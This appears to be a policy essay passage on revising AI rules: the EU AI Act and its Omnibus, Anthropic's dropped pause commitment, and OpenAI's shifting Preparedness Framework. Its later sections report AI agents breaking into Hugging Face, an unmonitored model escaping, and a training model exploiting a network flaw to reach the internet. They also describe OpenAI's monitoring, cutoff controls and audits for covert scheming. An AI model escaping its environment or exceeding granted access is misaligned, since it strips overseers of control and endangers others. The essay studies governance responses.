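*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper covering cases from climate to AI, recommends this as the default for new technologies, mainly because regulators begin with little information and the technology keeps changing after they act. Where a technology might have extreme effects, the paper also advises regulators to specify those effects first and work through imagined scenarios before anything happens. Where people might evade a rule or turn against it, it advises regulators to prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it. For example, a licensing body could expect some companies to move their training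 abroad, and plan for dangerous models that it never had a chance to refuse to license.

Frequent reviews have drawbacks as well, since they take up staff time, make it harder for companies to plan, and give lobbyists more chances to weaken the rules. Suppose each review costs *R*, and the annual harm from an outdated rule grows by *d* for every year since the last review. If reviews take place every *T* years, the average annual cost is *R*/*T* + *dT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*d*). If *R* is 9 and *d* is 2, the best interval is three years. If the technology changes so fast that *d* is 8, the best interval is eighteen months. So when rules go out of date four times as fast, reviews should be only twice as frequent. But a designer would have to guess *d* before seeing how fast the rule went out of date, which is a reason to let the regulator change the timetable too.

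Regulators have rarely worked this way. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for "planned adaptation" in American environmental, health and safety regulation. They counted a programme only if it was committed to revising its rules and took steps to produce the knowledge needed to do so. They found only a handful of good examples, though they called their work an initial survey, so it can't give a precise rate.

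One of their examples was the control of fine particles in the air. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, and the government funds research on the particles' effects on health. The agency set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. This shows that a regulator can tighten a limit as evidence accumulates, which the NIH never had to do with its guidelines on recombinant DNA. But the agency has missed the five-year deadline. After revising its particle standards in 1987, it completed the next review in 1997, and only because the American Lung Association sued and a court set a date.

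Supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes could supply evidence before a rule is final. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016 and admitted companies in successive groups. This allowed Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche to compare young financial companies that had already entered with others that had not. They found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half.

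This may be good news for the companies. Investors perhaps saw admission as a sign of quality, or expected fewer problems with the regulator later. But the regulator chose whom to admit, so some of the difference could reflect its choices despite the researchers' precautions. The study also can't show whether the regulator learned anything that improved its rules, or whether customers were better off. A sandbox that admitted dangerous products without alarming anyone might produce the same figures. To find out whether sandboxes improve regulation, researchers would have to compare rules developed through sandboxes with rules developed without them.

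### Who runs the experiment

The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin developed a general theory of institutions that learn, which they call experimentalist governance. It owes much to Dewey and works in a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and on provisional ways to measure progress.
2. Local bodies decide for themselves how to pursue the goals.
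3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly and let their peers compare them with other approaches.
4. Everyone involved revises the goals, measures and procedures in light of what they have learned.

The European Union's water law, one of their examples, requires governments to achieve "good" water quality, and national officials and scientists then work together on what this means for different rivers and lakes. For AI, a legislature could set the goal that no model should help people cause mass harm, let several regulators or approved testing bodies develop their own methods, and require them to publish and compare the results.

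Sabel and Zeitlin's theory leaves most rules open, but somebody still has to set the first goals, choose who takes part and make sure beforehand that they will report honestly. The theory is therefore partly a proposal to settle the procedure for learning early and treat everything else, including the goals, as provisional.

*Experimentation* (2018), a chapter in a book on climate governance, argues that hopeful accounts of experimentation neglect power. It cites an attempt in the Netherlands to find better energy, transport and farming systems through experiments. Officials and large companies that already dominated those industries captured the process, shaping the agenda and the evaluation of results around the growth of particular firms.

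In the chapter's main example, experiments settled a political question without anyone appearing to decide it. In the late 1980s, governments disagreed about whether rich countries should be able to meet their climate commitments by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Some cared most about fairness between countries or sharing technology, and others about using private money to cut emissions cheaply. While they argued, supporters began pilot projects, including one in which electricity companies paid to plant forests in Guatemala. The experts who ran the pilots focused on measuring emission cuts per dollar invested. They concluded that investors would need credits they could use, and in 2001 governments adopted a system of this kind.

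The pilots produced knowledge about how to measure emissions, but they couldn't show which arrangement was fairest because the experts hadn't designed them to test that. The sandbox study has a similar limitation. A government that judged an AI sandbox by how much capital its companies raised could run honest trials for years without learning whether the companies' models were safe.

A legislature faces the same pressures when it writes a statute, so this objection doesn't show that fixed rules are better than experiments. *Experimentation* recommends a democratic constitution for experiments, with public scrutiny of the choices that experts usually present as technical. For the licensing body, that could mean giving groups outside the industry a right to propose trials, and publishing the measures of success before each trial begins. A court could also enforce the review date. The legislature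 would need to put these provisions in the original statute, before any company had an interest in the first trial's result.

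## AI rules revised since 2023

Legislators and AI companies have written rules for models that did not exist yet, then revised the rules as the models arrived. These revisions are easiest to trace in the European Union's AI Act and the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, because each has gone through several public versions.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence about AI may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare. Collingridge worried that people lose control of a technology as it spreads. Even a government that kept full control would face the evidence dilemma, because a new ability can appear between one model and the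 next and cause harm before anyone has studied it.

The report describes two partial solutions. A rule can name in advance the evidence that will trigger stricter precautions, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Either way, rule-makers decide early what counts as evidence and who has to act on it, and leave the rest until the evidence is available. This fails if the people bound by the rule can rewrite the trigger just before it is met.

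So when a rule changes, an outsider needs some way of telling whether its authors learned something or gave in. Four questions help:

1. Did they state beforehand what would make them revise the rule?
2. What new evidence did they cite?
3. Who decided, and did that person or body gain from the change?
4. Does the new rule serve the original aim at least as well as the old one would have?

The NIH's relaxation of its recombinant DNA guidelines does well on the second question, because Rowe and Martin had tested the danger in mice. It does less well on the third, because many of the scientists judging the risks wanted the research to proceed. A revision that fails one of the questions can still be right, but each failure gives outsiders less reason to trust it.

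### From intended uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. For a toy or a lift, European law sets essential requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and the manufacturer shows that its product complies before selling it. The draft treated AI in much the same way. It banned a few practices, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, lending and policing. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended mostly on the purpose its provider intended.

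A program that ranks job applicants has an intended purpose, but a large language model can rank applicants, write poems or explain chemistry. The draft had no rules for such general-purpose models. A small company that turned one into a hiring tool would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

The draft did contain a revision clause, which let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they fell within eight named areas. But the drafters had overlooked a kind of model that has no particular use, and the clause gave the Commission no power to deal with such models. Britain's embryo law had the same weakness, since ministers could add new purposes for research but couldn't change the definition of an embryo.

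The EU was lucky that its draft AI Act was not yet law, because it could still add rules for general-purpose AI. Member governments had been discussing such AI since late 2021, and the joint position they adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 already included some duties for it. ChatGPT is often credited with the additions but was only partly responsible, and it probably did more to make the duties stricter than to introduce them. The European Parliament added its own version of the duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, and in December the negotiators settled on two tiers of duties.

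Under the final Act of 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

### A threshold that can be argued with

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When legislators agreed on this threshold, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty.

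A threshold that became outdated this quickly would be a serious mistake if it were a ban. It does less damage as a presumption, which only determines whether the developer or the Commission must argue first and can be corrected in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds that include its abilities and its number of users.

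The Commission may also change the figure, for instance if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Legislators therefore set a figure and specified in the same law who could change it and for what reasons. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added two more numbers without amending the Act. Roughly speaking, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the developer of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

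Most of the detail of the safety duties is in a code of practice finished in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Under the code, each developer writes its own safety framework, states in advance which levels of risk it would not accept, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. Every framework has to cover the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the safety duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

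This arrangement depends on companies to fill in the rules, as Sabel and Zeitlin's local bodies would. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May explaining how its existing practices fit the code and a Californian law. Unlike a purely voluntary policy, the arrangement now lets a public body check what companies do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had already applied for a year by then, during which developers faced no risk of a fine. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened about three weeks before that year ended.

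### The postponed half of the AI Act

The Act's older rules, on high-risk systems, have run into more difficulty than the rules legislators added late. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the EU brought into force the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

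The official aims were to reduce the burden on companies and to address what Lewis Silkin calls "acknowledged implementation challenges". The main challenge was that European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards, and several governments were late appointing regulators. Under product safety law, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and the regulator might have disagreed.

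The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The proposal would have tied the start date more closely to actual progress on the standards, but it would also have given everyone who wanted a delay a reason to slow down the standards, which are written largely by experts employed by industry. Fixed dates avoid that problem, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing vague duties and postponing them a second time.

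The Omnibus is only partly a retreat. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes, including new prohibited categories of AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* calls the amendments targeted. But people whom a biased hiring program rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the 2024 Act would have given them, and nobody claimed to have found such programs safer than legislators had thought.

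Between 2021 and 2026, the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights hardly changed, and neither did the idea that duties should increase with risk. The largest changes were to the rules and decision procedures. Legislators added rules for models and a new office to supervise them, and changed the dates. In the Omnibus, the Commission did not propose changing the figure of 10²⁵, although it looks like the most fragile part of the design.

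### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the four containment levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The company would test its models as they grew, and if one gained a dangerous ability, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. Anthropic defined the safeguards for the next level and promised to define the level after that before reaching it. The policy was an explicit attempt to fix a decision procedure early and leave the rules for later.

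PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original text, which also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to comply with the required safeguards.

Version 3.0 of February 2026 dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company reasons that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise Anthropic would fall behind and safety would suffer. Some demanding safeguards have therefore become recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard of protection against most hacking operations by the most capable states. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. In a statement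 reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new version also introduced public Risk Reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned improvements. Anthropic (2026) presented them as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how the company assesses its own risks, but they no longer have a promise about what it will do.

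Whether the argument about competitors works depends on how they would respond to a pause. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2 percent chance of a catastrophe, so that the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one company pauses and the others don't change, the risk falls to 7.8 percent. But if the careful company's absence makes the other four less careful, and the risk from each rises to 2.5 percent, the total is back at 9.6 percent. So Anthropic needs to claim that its rivals would not only continue but become about a quarter more dangerous without it, for instance because it would lose its influence on industry practice or on legislation. This might be true, but it is hard to check, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has a reason to believe it.

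Critics were angrier about the change of promise than about the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the employee accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. A reader replying to the post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

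The earlier texts partly support the employee. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable ones. By 2026, ordinary competitive pressure was reason enough. Someone who relied on the 2023 text therefore had no warning of the 2026 change.

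Anthropic may still pause even though it has dropped its duty to do so. In late 2026 it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company may therefore be about as cautious as before, but governments and rivals now have to guess when it would pause.

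### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI followed with its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The framework graded a model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once precautions were in place, and would keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. OpenAI called these thresholds "speculative" and promised to refine them.

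The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tightened some of them and loosened others. In 2023, one way for a model to be rated critical for cyberattacks was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help. In the 2025 version, it only had to do this in many well-defended systems that matter in the real world. Hardly any model could succeed in all projects, so the new wording made the strictest precautions easier to trigger.

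On the other hand, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. It now tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said persuasion didn't meet these criteria and planned to handle it through usage policies. Yet in 2023 it had described a model with critical persuasive ability as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The 2025 text explains why persuasion fails the criteria but cites no evidence that the earlier fear was mistaken, and the same people wrote and applied the criteria. Three months later, the EU's code of practice required every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI signed it, which brought persuasion back as a legal concern.

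The 2025 version also addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. But it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. This clause is better than a general warning that commitments may change, because an outsider could check at least two of the conditions, though OpenAI would still judge the others itself.

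The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model with critical abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not specify them in 2025. It wrote that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

The first dispute, over a lower threshold, began in February 2026, when OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first with high cyber abilities. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), critics claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misaligned models that its framework required. OpenAI answered that these applied only to a model that could also act independently for long periods. The framework can be read either way, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but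 describes the risk they address as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was correct, as a court would for an ordinary law. In July the agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to make the safeguards compulsory even on OpenAI's reading.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports early signs that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and cut risky work off from the internet. It also admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after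 the Hugging Face breach* reports that the escaped model had not been monitored at all.

Under the new rules, detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that a significant number of Astra projects stayed paused until they could meet the stricter standard.

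OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was critical, the first to get that designation. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger protections against misuse. The promised update to the framework doesn't seem to have come before the release. OpenAI had said in August that it would "evolve" the framework, and on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a text that would codify its new practices. OpenAI may have kept to the letter of its rule, which required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it specified them in the weeks when a finished or nearly finished model was waiting for release, a situation the 2025 version of the framework was meant to avoid.

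A second failure followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, and later built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release. It also said that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

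It is less clear who carries out these rules inside the company. The 2023 framework gave the daily work to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, as well as the company's reply that the team still exists.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether they could still monitor their models reliably. OpenAI argued for common standards partly on the grounds that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had made a similar argument in February, but OpenAI made it after pausing.

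OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure how capable a model is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that on average gives the next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores. One reason is that they divide text differently. A model that predicts each half of a word with probability one in ten predicts the whole word with probability one in a hundred, so the same model scores 10 if its makers split the word and 100 if they don't. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps before answering. OpenAI's published scores come from internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal has an aim, a criterion and the outline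 of a procedure, but no designated enforcer.

### Learning or retreat

| Revision | Trigger stated beforehand? | New evidence cited | Who decided | Effect on the original aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU adds rules for general-purpose models, 2022–24 | No | Widely used models with no single purpose | Elected legislators and governments | Serves it better |
| EU postpones high-risk duties, 2026 | No | Late standards and regulators | Elected legislators and governments | Delays it |
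| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | Only a general promise to refine | None about persuasion itself | The company | Narrows it |
| Anthropic drops its duty to pause, 2026 | Partly, in terms that grew broader | Rivals and governments had not followed | The company | Disputed |
| OpenAI tightens its controls, 2026 | Partly | Two escapes and tests of Astra | The company | Serves it better, after harm to others |

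The EU's first revision is the clearest case of learning, although it fails the first question because nobody had said in 2021 what would show that the approach was too narrow. Negotiators noticed the problem anyway, and they could act because the ordinary legislative process was still open. OpenAI's changes in 2026 also show learning, since the evidence was about the danger itself and the company accepted large costs in response. But much of that evidence came from a break-in at another company, and under a better rule it would have come from a test.

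The Omnibus and Anthropic's version 3.0 are harder to judge. In both cases, the reported problem was that the rule was harder to carry out, because standards were missing or because competitors hadn't followed. No one reported that AI was less dangerous than believed when the rule was written. Such difficulty can be a good reason to revise a rule. Wiens would count it as a failure of causal diagnosis, and designers should want to hear about it. But the public learns nothing new about the risk from either change, so the original case for protection still stands. The EU kept the duties and set a later date for them. Anthropic replaced its duty with reports, which makes its change look more like a retreat, even if its argument about competitors is correct.

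A rule-maker could satisfy the first question too easily by writing a very broad trigger, such as "we may revise this if circumstances change," which covers every possible revision in advance. The answer is informative only if the trigger is narrow enough that people could notice it hadn't occurred. Tightening a rule doesn't prove learning either, because a company under investigation might adopt impressive controls for appearances. Outsiders would need to see whether those controls worked.

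### Independent audits

California nearly made such a check mandatory in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they were complying with the law, and to publish a redacted version of the report. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing threshold. The threshold written into the statute would therefore have applied for only two years, leaving it little time to go out of date.

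Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law aimed at size could give the public false confidence. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. His objection is one half of the evidence dilemma. The bill's supporters could have replied with the other half, since audits are a way to get the evidence he wanted.

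SB 53, the law he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This makes answering the second question of the test a legal duty, although the law doesn't require the justification to be good. A state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

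Meanwhile, audits have begun by agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developers' intentions and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the company's largest training run of one kind, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

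These evaluators will probably see more than any state inspector could today. But OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms with them, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. SB 1047 would have only partly solved this problem. Developers would still have hired their own auditors, as companies hire their own financial auditors, but they could not have ended the audits once the findings became unwelcome. A licensing body could go further by collecting the auditors' fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself.
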